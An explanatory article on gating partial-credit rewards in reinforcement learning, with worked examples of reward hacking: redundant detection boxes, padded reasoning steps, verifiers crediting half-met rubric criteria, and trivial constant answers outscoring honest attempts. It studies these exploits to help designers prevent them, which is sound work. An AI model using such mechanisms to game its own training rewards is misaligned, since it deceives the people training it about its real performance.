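# Gating partial-credit rewards in reinforcement learning: how invalid outputs earn reward and how validity conditions stop them

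## Partial credit, degenerate outputs and gates

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or a person gives the attempt a numerical score, called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much recent training of language models uses rewards that a program computes, for instance by comparing an answer with a key. Such a reward can also give credit for parts of an answer, but an output can then earn credit for its parts and still be useless as a whole. A common fix is a *gate*, a condition that the output has to meet before the credit for its parts counts.

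The *policy* is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible output. A *rollout* is one complete output that the trainer samples from the policy and scores. For a chatbot this is usually one full response to a prompt, but for a model that uses tools it can include several searches and replies. The methods discussed here never show the policy a correct answer. They only make some of its own rollouts more likely than others, so the scores must distinguish good rollouts from bad ones for training to work.

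### Why anyone gives partial credit

An all-or-nothing reward, the natural first choice, gives 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 for everything else. On hard tasks, every rollout for a prompt may fail and score 0, so the scores cannot separate a mostly correct attempt from gibberish. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training runs on small clusters, describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics with eight rollouts per prompt. On roughly 70% of the steps, the reward was 0.0 and the loss was exactly 0. Verma had drafted the order to kill the run before noticing that the other steps, where some rollouts succeeded, had a healthy mean reward of 0.48.

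Pass-or-fail rewards are a bigger problem for structured output than for most tasks, because one missing bracket can invalidate a good answer. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a pass-or-fail check against the required format and rejects it because the signal is too sparse to optimise well.

*Partial credit* is reward for getting some components of an answer right when the whole answer is wrong. Two failed rollouts can then earn different rewards, so the trainer can reinforce the better one.

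The blog tutorial *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026) illustrates this with military press releases from Afghanistan. One reports that an Afghan and coalition force detained three suspected insurgents in Kandahar on 20 February 2011. The policy has to return a JSON object (JSON is a text format that software can read into named fields) with four fields: the date, the province, the event type "detention" and the detained count, 3. The obvious partial-credit reward is the fraction of these fields that match the correct values.

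Suppose one rollout is a well-formed record with the right date, province and event type but the wrong count, 2. Another is the sentence "I think this was a detention operation somewhere in Kandahar," which contains two of the four right values. A database can load the record, with one number wrong, but it can't load the sentence.

Whether the sentence earns anything depends on how the scorer processes it. The tutorial's scorer returns 0 for anything that is not an object, before counting any fields. A more lenient scorer would search the raw text for the expected values, which can be reasonable early in training, when few outputs may parse. But lenient scorers can look better than they are. Verma describes one for mathematics that fell back on the last number in the text. It extracted an answer nearly 100% of the time, but that answer was often an intermediate figure.

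### The additive reward and the gated reward

Let $R_{\text{main}}$ measure success itself: 1 if a readable record has all four fields right, 0 otherwise. Let $R_{\text{part}}$ be the fraction of right values that the lenient scorer finds, and let $w$ be a weight. The additive reward is

$$R = R_{\text{main}} + w \cdot R_{\text{part}}$$

Here $w \cdot R_{\text{part}}$ is a *shaped term*, a part of the reward that the designer adds to guide learning, beyond the measure of success. The gated reward puts one more factor in front of it:

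$$R = R_{\text{main}} + g \cdot w \cdot R_{\text{part}}$$

The factor $g$ is the gate. If the output passes a test called the *validity condition*, the gate is *open* ($g = 1$) and the shaped term counts. Otherwise the gate is *closed* ($g = 0$) and the shaped term is dropped. In the example, the output passes if it parses as a JSON object with the four named fields. With $w = 0.5$, the scores are as follows.

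| Output | $R_{\text{main}}$ | $R_{\text{part}}$ | $g$ | Additive | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record, all four fields right | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| Record, three fields right | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Record, one field right | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Sentence with two right values | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Sentence with no right value | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

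The gate changes one row. Both rewards rank the nearly right record above the sentence. But the additive reward also ranks the sentence, which no database can load, above the record in the third row, which supplies one usable field. This ranking is backwards if the exact measure is the number of correct fields that reach the database. A reward's *selection error* is how often it gives the higher score to the output that is worse by an exact measure, when comparing two outputs.

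Chen, Aida and colleagues (2026), in *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader*, used a reward of this kind to train a model to turn Japanese document pages into JSON. Their reward is a weighted sum of six part scores, with 0.45 of the weight on text and 0.20 on tables, multiplied by a validity factor. Output that does not parse, breaks off early or degenerates badly earns zero, no matter how much of its text is correct. The reward has no separate $R_{\text{main}}$, so the gate covers all of it. They report no run without the gate, so their results don't show how much it contributed.

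*SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for structured output from Apple, also gives invalid JSON a small penalty, a score of −0.1. Valid JSON scores the square of the fraction of matching fields, multiplied by 0.8 if the output doesn't follow the required schema. The nearly right record would score 0.75 squared, about 0.56, and the sentence would score −0.1.

These gates on JSON parsing are *hard gates*, which take only the values 0 and 1. A *soft gate* rises gradually with a score for validity or correctness. The condition can also be a threshold on another reward, as in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), where an easy reward counts only if a harder one reaches a set value.

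### How scores become training signal

A reward of 0.25 means nothing by itself. What matters is what the training algorithm does with it, and much of the work on gates uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt the trainer samples a group of $G$ rollouts and scores them. It then computes for each rollout a *group-relative advantage*:

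$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of all $G$ rewards in the group. The trainer makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), explains that a rollout's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other rollouts from the same prompt. Adding 10 to every reward in a group therefore leaves the advantages unchanged.

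Suppose a group of four outputs from the table contains the nearly right record, the sentence with two right values, and two sentences with none. Under the additive reward, they score 0.375, 0.25, 0 and 0, with a mean of about 0.156. Using the population standard deviation, the record gets an advantage of +1.35, the sentence with two right values gets +0.58, and the other two get −0.96 each. The trainer therefore makes the sentence with two right values more likely, even though it is useless. Under the gated reward, the scores are 0.375, 0, 0 and 0, so the record's advantage is +1.73 and each sentence's is −0.58. The trainer now makes all three sentences less likely.

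Keeping the additive reward but making $w$ small would not change the advantages in this group. None of the four rollouts has earned any $R_{\text{main}}$, so $w$ multiplies both the differences in the numerator and the standard deviation in the denominator, and it cancels. A weight of 0.005 gives the same advantages as a weight of 0.5. Liu and colleagues show the general effect with groups of two, where total rewards of (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all produce advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. Some GRPO variants don't divide by the standard deviation. In those, a small $w$ does reduce the effect of partial credit on the update, whether or not that credit is useful.

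The danger also depends on the other outputs in the group. If the sentence is grouped with one perfect record and two nearly correct ones, the additive scores are 1.5 for the perfect record, 0.375 for each nearly correct one and 0.25 for the sentence. The sentence then has an advantage of −0.74, so the trainer suppresses it even without a gate. The loophole matters most while the policy rarely succeeds, which is also when designers most want partial credit.

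### Overlap between boxes

Partial credit for locating objects in images usually starts from *IoU* (intersection over union), the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. For example, suppose the target and predicted boxes are both 10 by 10 units, and the prediction is 5 units too far to the right. The boxes overlap in an area of 5 × 10 = 50 and together cover 100 + 100 − 50 = 150, so the IoU is one third.

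Verma rates IoU as hard to exploit, because overlap is nearly the goal of this task. Counting matching words in an answer is a looser measure, since a text can share many words with the right answer and still not answer the question. However, IoU doesn't distinguish near misses from distant ones. If a predicted box is 20 units too far to the right and no longer overlaps the object, its IoU is zero, the same as if it were 200 units off. A designer might therefore add credit for each correct coordinate. But the box that is 20 units off still has the correct top and bottom edges, so it would earn half the coordinate credit without touching the object. *Hi-Token* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts coordinate accuracy in its bounding-box reward only when the IoU exceeds 0.01.

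### Wrong outputs, degenerate outputs and reward hacking

The record with a count of 2 is merely wrong, because it has the form the task requires and one correction would improve it. A record with all four fields wrong is also merely wrong. Sometimes the answer key is at fault. The press-release data spells one province both "Paktia" and "Paktya", so a strict comparison marks down a correct record when its spelling differs from the key's.

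A *degenerate output* scores on some reward terms but is invalid or useless for the task. Examples are the sentence about Kandahar under the additive reward and the box beside the object under coordinate credit. Whether an output is degenerate depends on the reward. Under the tutorial's strict scorer, the Kandahar sentence earns nothing, so it is an ordinary failure. It also depends on who will use the output, because a human clerk could recover two facts from the sentence.

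*Reward hacking* occurs over the course of training, when the policy raises the training reward while the intended performance stalls or falls. An update rule that reinforces whatever scores well is enough to cause this, without any intent on the policy's part. In one of Verma's runs, the training score of a search agent stood at about 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) points out that researchers normally have to infer reward hacking from separate evaluations like this one, because they lack the true reward for each rollout. The extraction task is unusually easy to check because anyone can count the fields that load.

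A single degenerate output is therefore not yet reward hacking. Such outputs can lead to it if the policy produces them often enough for the trainer to reinforce them and they earn more reward than the other rollouts in their groups.

When an output fails the validity condition, the gate sets $g = 0$, which removes the shaped term and leaves only the reward from the ungated terms. If that reward is zero and no valid output scores below zero, the invalid output cannot outrank a valid one. The gate does not stop degenerate outputs that pass the validity condition. For example, a policy that answered every press release with a JSON record reading "Kandahar, detention" would pass the JSON test each time and earn credit whenever the guess happened to fit.

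A gate discards information about invalid outputs. When it is closed, the sentence with two right values scores the same as the sentence with none, although the first may well come from a policy that reads the document better. This matters little if valid outputs are common, but if they are rare, most rollouts lose the partial credit that was meant to distinguish them. Verma gated the search agent's shaped terms on the correctness of its answers and reports that the hacking stopped. But Verma also notes that the gate was open on a meaningful share of rollouts, and warns that on a task where it almost never opens, nearly all rewards would be zero again.

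## How partial credit has been exploited in reinforcement learning

Researchers have reported exploits of partial credit in robot control, object detection, mathematics and medical question answering. In these cases, the policy earned credit in one of four ways: it satisfied one component of the reward without doing the task, added extras that carried no penalty, repeated a step that was rewarded every time, or met half of a criterion and received full credit for it. A gate that stops one of these exploits can be useless against another, so it helps to identify the mechanism first.

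### One component satisfied in isolation

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. When only a finished stack earned reward, the arm failed to learn the task, because random movements almost never produce a stack. The researchers therefore rewarded intermediate stages too. At each time step, the arm could earn 0.125 for keeping its fingertips close to the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it, and 1 for a completed stack.

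The program counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 cm above the table, on the assumption that it could only be that high if the arm was holding it. In one version of the reward, the arm flipped the brick instead of grasping it, because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. The researchers don't specify the point or the correction. If the point was on the underside of the brick, for example, turning the brick over could have earned the reward by raising the point while the brick stayed on the table.

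Popov and colleagues also saw the arm learn grips that earned the credit for reaching and grasping but were unsuitable for stacking. In both failures, the policy earned a reward component that the designers had taken as a sign of progress but got no closer to a stack.

Their full reward includes what amounts to an early gate. The arm earns between 0.25 and 0.5 for bringing the brick closer to its place on the second brick, but only while grasping it. Without this condition, the arm could earn some of the credit by pushing the brick along the table. The gate still depends on measuring the grasp correctly. If the program judged the grasp from the same faulty reference point, flipping the brick would meet the condition.

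When the arm started with both bricks on the table and earned credit only for reaching, grasping and stacking, it never got past grasping. It learned the whole task once the reward also included smooth distance terms, one of which was the gated term. The researchers report no run with that term ungated, so the gate's contribution is unknown.

### Extras that cost nothing

In object detection, a policy outputs a list of boxes, and it can always make the list longer. *VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to find objects in an image from a list of descriptions. Each list included one to three decoy descriptions from other training examples. The model had to return a box and a label, in JSON, for each object it found. It earned 1 for the correct format, plus the *mean average precision* (mAP) of its boxes. This standard detection score combines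 the share of true objects the model finds with the share of its boxes that are correct, averaged over the object categories.

Wrong boxes normally lower mAP, but the official evaluation software for COCO, a widely used image dataset, skips any category that has no true object in the images being scored. The trainer scored one image at a time, so boxes for decoy categories did not lower the score. The policy learned to predict every category on the list. Its outputs grew much longer over training and filled with redundant boxes, including exact duplicates, but still earned a relatively high reward under plain mAP.

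The repair was to multiply mAP by a factor that shrinks when the model returns too many boxes:

$$R = \min\left(1, \frac{L_{\text{true}}}{L_{\text{pred}}}\right) \cdot \text{mAP}$$

$L_{\text{true}}$ is the number of true objects and $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the number of boxes returned. If an image contains two of the listed objects, a model that returns two boxes keeps its full mAP, and a model that returns ten keeps a fifth of its mAP.

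On a filtered version of COCO, the model scored 14.2 mAP before this training, 11.8 after training on plain mAP, the exploitable reward, and 21.1 after training with the extra factor. Training on plain mAP lowered the score because the test covered the whole dataset, where each of the 80 categories occurs somewhere, so the software no longer skipped the superfluous boxes.

The factor multiplies the rest of the reward, as a gate would, but it depends on how many boxes the model returns rather than on whether the output is valid. It never falls when the model returns too few boxes. Shen and colleagues found that precision on COCO improved more than recall (the share of true objects found) at all three model sizes they trained. They attribute this to the factor making the models more conservative.

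#### Boxes that shrink or grow

A box can also gain or lose area without becoming more useful. In *GUI-G1*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to locate buttons, icons and text on screenshots. The model returns a box, which counts as accurate if its centre, where a click would land, lies inside the target. The researchers compared an IoU reward with a *hit reward*, which is 1 if the centre is inside the target and 0 otherwise.

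The hit reward raised accuracy but shrank the boxes, and IoU fell later in training. The IoU reward enlarged the boxes and raised IoU but lowered accuracy.

A policy can raise its IoU reward by widening a box even when the click still misses. Suppose the target is 10 by 10 units and the predicted box is the same size but 6 units too far to the right. The IoU is 0.25, and a click at the box's centre misses the target by 1 unit. If the policy keeps this centre but widens the box to 22 units, the box covers the whole target and the IoU rises to 0.45, although the click still misses. A 2 by 2 box in the middle of the target gives a perfect click but an IoU of only 0.04. The extra area lowers the IoU, but in this case the extra overlap raises it by more.

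Zhou and colleagues call both growing and shrinking boxes reward hacking. For an agent that only needs to click, I would count only the growing boxes as a failure, since the shrinking ones came with better accuracy.

Their repair combined the two rewards and added a third term for box size:

$$R = R_{\text{hit}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{IoU}} + 0.125\,R_{\text{box}}$$

$R_{\text{box}}$ is the harmonic mean of four scores, one for each edge of the predicted box. Each score is 1 minus the edge's error as a fraction of the image size. In comparison runs on about 300 examples from each of three domains, adding this term improved both accuracy and IoU. With this term alone, the model failed to produce output in the correct format. The researchers suspect the cause is that even badly placed boxes earn credit. On an image 100 units wide, the box that is 6 units off scores 0.97. The same weakness led Zhu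 and colleagues to require some overlap before coordinate accuracy counts.

*GUI-G²* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) replaced hit-or-miss scoring with two smooth terms. One falls as the distance between the predicted and true centres grows. The other treats the predicted and true boxes as bell-shaped distributions and measures their overlap, so it falls if the boxes differ in size. The table applies all these rewards to the example, on an image of 100 by 100 units.

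| Predicted box | Hit | IoU | Hit, IoU and box-size sum | Sum of the smooth terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 1.00 | 1.375 | 2.00 |
| 2 × 2, centred on the target | 1 | 0.04 | 1.130 | 1.38 |
| 10 × 10, 6 units off | 0 | 0.25 | 0.184 | 1.32 |
| 22 × 10, 6 units off | 0 | 0.45 | 0.235 | 1.30 |

The three-part sum ranks both hits far above both misses, which IoU alone does not. But it still scores the widened miss above the ordinary one, because widening raises the IoU by 0.20 and lowers the box-size term by only 0.002. If every rollout in a group misses, the wider box therefore gets the higher group-relative advantage. With the smooth terms, the ordinary miss scores higher, but only by 0.02, and the gap between hits and misses is much smaller.

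### A step that pays every time

Shen and colleagues explain reward hacking with an imagined maze in which an agent earns 1 for each step and 100 for finding the exit. If the exit is 20 steps away, an agent that walks straight to it earns 120 in total. An agent that walks in circles earns more than this after 121 steps, and its total keeps growing with each further step.

The stacking robot had a milder version of this problem. Under one reward function, the arm picked up the brick but never stacked it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward. Suppose that 100 time steps remain. Holding the brick throughout earns 25, while letting go and completing the stack after ten unrewarded steps earns 90. If a failed attempt earns nothing and later rewards aren't discounted, trying to stack earns more on average only if it succeeds more than 28% of the time.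 A policy that is still learning to stack may succeed much less often.

Language models have exploited the same weakness by adding reasoning steps. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The model earned 5 for a correct final answer and up to 1 for each reasoning step. The step scores came from a *process reward model*, a second network trained to judge whether the solution is correct so far.

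The researchers added up the step scores, so the total had no upper limit. The policy learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, and eventually steps of a single word or an emoji. In one solution, generic steps such as "Understand pattern" scored between 0.93 and 0.98, and later steps such as "ready" and "nothing" scored between 0.12 and 0.20, for a total of 146.42. At 0.15 per step, 34 worthless steps are enough to outweigh the reward for a correct answer.

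Gao and colleagues tested two repairs. *Clip* subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step score $s_k$ and caps the result at zero:

$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0, and a step that scores 0.15 gets a reward of -0.75. Extra steps can never raise the total, and those that score below 0.9 lower it.

*Delta* pays differences between neighbouring steps. In a solution with $K$ steps, the rewards are

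$$r_k = \begin{cases} s_k - s_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ s_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

These rewards add up to $s_1$ because every later score cancels out. For example, if five steps score 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, the raw scores add up to 4.78, and 100 further steps at 0.15 would add another 15. Under Delta, the total is 0.98 with or without the extra steps. Individual steps still receive useful feedback, because the rewards from any step onward add up to that step's score.

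The table gives the model's accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, when it always chooses the most likely next token.

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Correct answer and raw step scores | 11.16% |
| Correct answer and Clip | 30.30% |
| Correct answer and Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answer, Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

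The figure for raw step scores comes from the first of five passes through the data because performance collapsed later. The repairs removed the damage, but the best combination scored less than one point higher than training on correct answers alone. At least for this model and this measure, most of the benefit came from preventing the step scores from doing harm.

Simpler fixes were less reliable. Standard normalisation of the step scores gave 29.66% after two passes but 12.36% after five. The researchers also tested a fixed penalty per step and rewards normalised by length, but both could still score an artificially padded solution above the original.

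### Half-met criteria

Open-ended questions rarely have an answer that a program can check. Many developers therefore use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt, and have a language model, the *verifier*, judge whether a response meets each one. If all the weights are positive, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $v_k$ is 1 if the verifier judges that the response meets it and 0 otherwise. A response can therefore earn partial credit on the rubric but not on any single criterion.

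A criterion can have several parts. For example, it might require the response to tell a patient to stop taking a drug and to see a doctor within a day. If the verifier accepts a response that only mentions stopping the drug, the response earns full credit for the criterion even though half of the required advice is missing.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with GRPO, using either GPT-4o-mini, a weak verifier, or GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger one. Three frontier models from different companies then judged the same responses against the same criteria, without influencing the training. At every 25th training step, the researchers calculated the weighted share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three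 judges rejected.

With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The training reward kept climbing while the judges' reward levelled off. With the stronger verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

Across all four runs, the verifiers wrongly gave credit 53,447 times. The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each error and then grouped the descriptions. In 36.0% of the errors, the response met only part of a compound criterion. In another 34.6%, the verifier credited something the response had not stated, and in the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a broadly matching topic. These proportions depend on a model's explanations, but they were similar for both verifiers, even though the weak one made about seven times as many errors.

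Clearer instructions may not be enough to fix this, because the grading prompt already required the verifier to return true only if the response met every part of a criterion. A compound criterion is in effect a gate expressed in words, since neither part should earn credit without the other. The gate fails when the verifier accepts a response that meets only one part.

To reduce reward hacking, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) proposes giving the verifier less to judge by using deterministic checks wherever a criterion allows them. It also proposes handling critical violations, such as repetitive text, separately. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for studying how verifier errors lead to hacking. Researchers can inject chosen biases into the verifier and observe the effect on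 training.

Even an accurate verifier can't make up for a rubric that leaves out important faults. After medical training with the stronger verifier, the three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's responses were more complete but less concise, less relevant and less factually correct. Mahmoud and colleagues found that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% depended on correctness or on leaving something out. They can't show that this imbalance caused the decline, but the pattern resembles the superfluous boxes in object detection, because added material could earn credit and the rubric penalized excess only lightly.

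### Which exploits a validity gate can stop

A validity gate withholds reward only from outputs that fail its condition, so it is well suited to reward components that a policy can satisfy in isolation. For example, a flipped brick fails a test of whether the fingers are holding it. The condition must measure something other than the component the policy is exploiting.

Outputs with superfluous boxes can still pass the validity condition. The detection model could list every category in valid JSON, so a format gate would not have withheld its reward. The same is true of an answer padded with extra cited reasons. A designer could include the number of boxes in the condition, but with a hard gate, a single extra box would remove all the credit. When there are two true objects and the model outputs three boxes, the factor in *VLM-R1* removes only a third of the reward, which leaves an incentive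 to improve.

Repeated steps are also hard to gate, because each one can be well formed and even correct. A stricter gate, like the one Verma used for the search agent, could count step scores only when the final answer is correct. This would have withheld the step scores from most of the padded mathematics solutions, since few of them were correct. But a correct solution would still pass the gate, and 100 worthless steps at 0.15 each would add 15 to its reward. Removing that incentive requires a cap on the total, as in Clip, or credit that cancels out, as in Delta. Potential-based shaping, a more general way to add credit for progress, also relies on cancellation.

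To stop half-met criteria from earning credit, a designer can move the gate from the verifier's instructions into the program. The verifier would judge each part separately, and the program would multiply the results, so one missing part would reduce the credit to zero. This could address the 36% of wrong credits that came from compound criteria, if the verifier judges each part accurately. It would do little about the other 64%, where the verifier misread the claims in the response.

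## Testing a reward for degenerate outputs before training

Designers usually discover exploits like these after a training run has gone wrong, but they could find some beforehand by manually scoring a few bad outputs. In *Agnostics* (2025), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve programming-contest problems in Lua. A program that passed every test earned 1, and one that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer earned 0.2. During training, the average partial credit rose faster than the average full credit. The model often announced a "draft" and then wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that printed only "0". Models trained this way did worse on Lua problems than a sister model trained on Fortran.

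A program that prints "0" always earns at least 0.2, while a genuine attempt may crash and earn nothing. If the attempt is right with probability $p$ and crashes with probability $q$, its expected reward is $p + 0.2(1 - p - q)$. This exceeds 0.2 only if $p > q/4$. For example, a model whose attempts crash 60% of the time earns more on average by printing "0" unless it solves at least 15% of the problems.

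The same check works for any reward that gives partial credit:

1. List the ways an output can be invalid or useless.
2. Compute the most that each of these outputs can earn.
3. Compare that with the reward for an honest but mediocre output, meaning a real attempt in the right form that lands some way off.

If an invalid output earns more than the mediocre honest attempt, the reward contains an *inversion*, which the policy may learn to exploit during training. A tie is also a warning, because the reward then gives the policy no incentive to make the honest attempt.

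### Scoring invalid boxes by hand

Zhu and colleagues published a bounding-box reward called Hi-GAR in August 2026. They used it to train a 3-billion-parameter model that draws a box around an object described in words. The model gives the left, top, right and bottom edges of the box as whole numbers from 0 to 999. It writes each number as three digit tokens, so a box takes 12 tokens. The reward has four terms:

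- **Format** ($R_{\text{fmt}}$) is 1 if the answer contains exactly 12 coordinate tokens, and 0 otherwise. An answer that the program cannot parse earns a total reward of zero.
- **Overlap** ($R_{\text{IoU}}$) is the IoU of the predicted and target boxes. If the corners are in reversed order, it is 0.
- **Coordinate accuracy** ($R_{\text{coord}}$) is the average of four scores, one per coordinate. A coordinate earns 1/6 if its error is below 50, another 1/3 if it is below 10, and another 1/2 if it is below 3.
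- **Bonus** ($R_{\text{bonus}}$) is 0.5 once the IoU reaches 0.5, plus 1.0 at 0.9 and 2.0 at 0.95, for a maximum of 3.5.

Without a gate, the total is

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{fmt}} + 1.0\,R_{\text{IoU}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{coord}} + 2.0\,R_{\text{bonus}}$$

A perfect box earns 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 7 = 9.

Suppose the target is [400, 400, 600, 600] and the model returns [400, 400, 600, 399]. The bottom edge of this box lies above its top edge, so the box encloses nothing and its IoU is zero. But it still earns 0.5 for passing the format check and 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 for matching three of the four coordinates exactly, for a total reward of 0.875.

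A valid box of the right size, [480, 480, 680, 680], is 80 units too far right and 80 too far down. Its overlap with the target is 120 × 120 = 14,400 and their union is 65,600, so the IoU is 0.22. Every coordinate is off by more than 50, so none of them earns anything. The total reward is 0.72, which is less than the reversed box earns.

The table adds some other outputs and shows what each term contributes after weighting.

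| Output | Format | IoU | Coordinates | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 7.0 | 9.000 |
| Shifted by 20 on both axes | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.083 | 1.0 | 2.264 |
| Shifted by 80 on both axes | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0.720 |
| The whole image | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.540 |
| Reversed, [400, 400, 600, 399] | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.875 |
| Flat, [400, 400, 600, 400] | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.875 |
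| Beside the target, [600, 400, 800, 600] | 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.750 |
| Unparseable text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are constructed cases. Zhu and colleagues warn that a degenerate box might match a corner coordinate, but they don't report a policy that exploited this. Their overlap gate also covers the bonus. With it, the reversed, flat and adjacent boxes each earn 0.5, less than any box in the table that overlaps the target.

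Varying the honest output shows how large the loophole is. If the honest box is off by the same distance on both axes, the reversed box outscores it once that distance reaches 53 units, about a quarter of the target's width. The target's shape also affects the reversed box's score. If the target is only 20 units tall, the reversed box's bottom edge is 21 units from the correct position, which is within the loosest tolerance and raises the total to 0.896.

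This inversion would probably have mattered little in Zhu and colleagues' own training, even without the gate. They first fine-tuned their model on 80,000 examples, and its rollouts averaged a reward of 6.22 in the first step of reinforcement learning, so a reversed box that earned 0.875 would have been one of the worst outputs in most groups.

The list of invalid outputs should also include malformed answers that the format check might miss. Zhu and colleagues describe a check that counts coordinate tokens and a parser that reads only their digit values. Each token also has a label for its axis and decimal place, but they don't mention testing whether these labels are in the right order. If there is no such test, a box with its horizontal and vertical labels swapped could earn the full 9 despite the gate, because the parser would still decode a perfect box.

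### Trivial answers and automatic mutations

A designer can find failures they didn't anticipate by scoring strategies that require no skill, such as giving the same answer every time. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) found that such strategies scored well in several of the 147 environments they used to train a 120-billion-parameter model.

In a chemistry environment, for example, the model had to propose the ingredients for making a given molecule. The grader compared structural features of the proposed ingredients with those of the true ones. But a molecule shares most of these features with its own ingredients, so repeating the molecule from the question scored 0.67, while honest wrong answers averaged between 0.37 and 0.59. In another environment, the model had to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs. Printing "error" for every test program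 earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended at exactly that score.

A scoring formula can block one trivial strategy but not another. In a cryptography environment, the program had to accept valid test cases and reject invalid ones, and the grader multiplied the two success rates. A program that accepts everything earns 1 × 0 = 0, but one that flips a coin for each case earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Zarov and colleagues simulated such a guesser and estimated that it would score about 12,200 in total, eight times as much as a partial but genuine implementation.

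One of their fixes for this kind of flaw is *Youden's J*, which adds the success rates on valid and invalid cases and subtracts 1. Both the coin flip and the constant answer earn zero, while a program that gets 90% of valid and 80% of invalid cases right earns 0.7. They also recommend automated tests to confirm that constant, empty, always-pass and always-fail answers score about zero.

Hi-GAR's format term would fail that test, because any 12 coordinate tokens earn 0.5. Well-formed boxes all receive this 0.5, so it does not affect their ranking. The rest of a constant box's reward depends on the dataset. A box around the whole image earns 0.54 on the example target, but at least 2.0 if the target fills half the image. A designer should therefore average the score of a constant answer over many training examples.

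For some rewards, a proof can cover a whole class of degenerate outputs. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) deals with a model that writes tests for programs. If the reward is the share of programs that pass, a test that passes everything earns the maximum. The paper proposes a reward based on *mutual information* instead, which measures how much the test result reveals about whether a program is correct. A test that passes every program or fails every program reveals nothing, so it earns exactly zero.

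However, mutual information does not measure the direction of the relationship. With two correct and two incorrect programs, a test that fails both correct ones and passes both incorrect ones scores 1 bit, as much as a perfect test. A gate therefore sets the reward to zero unless correct programs pass more often than incorrect ones. The proof guarantees that these kinds of useless tests earn nothing, or close to nothing when their results are unrelated to correctness and there are many programs.

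A designer can also generate bad outputs automatically. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) does this with *fuzzing*, a software-testing method that feeds a program many altered inputs. For a tool call written in JSON, the fuzzer might remove a required key, name the wrong tool, change a value, repeat a key or surround the object with other text. A loose checker and a strict checker then score each output. Any output that only the loose checker accepts points to a possible loophole.

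Ray's loose JSON checker checked only for the required keys and accepted 87.4% of the incorrect tool calls. Checking the tool's name reduced this to 74.8%, and checking the argument values reduced it to 37.4%. Three further checks, which rejected extra keys, duplicate keys and surrounding text, reduced it to zero. Comparing acceptance rates in this way shows which checks are worth adding.

A low acceptance rate can mislead, though. Ray also tested jsonschema, an existing open-source validator, which accepted none of 80 incorrect calls. But it had failed to parse any of them, so the result doesn't show whether it would reject a well-formed call with the wrong content. Ray therefore recommends reporting how many outputs a checker could parse along with its error rate.

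Ray planted the bugs in the loose checkers and trained no neural network on those checkers. The experiments therefore show that fuzzing can find known kinds of bug, but not how often a language model would exploit them. Even thorough checks before training are unlikely to find every flaw. Zarov and colleagues audited their environments before launch but still merged 305 fixes during the run, and they first found many types of flaw in the model's rollouts.

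### Measuring selection error

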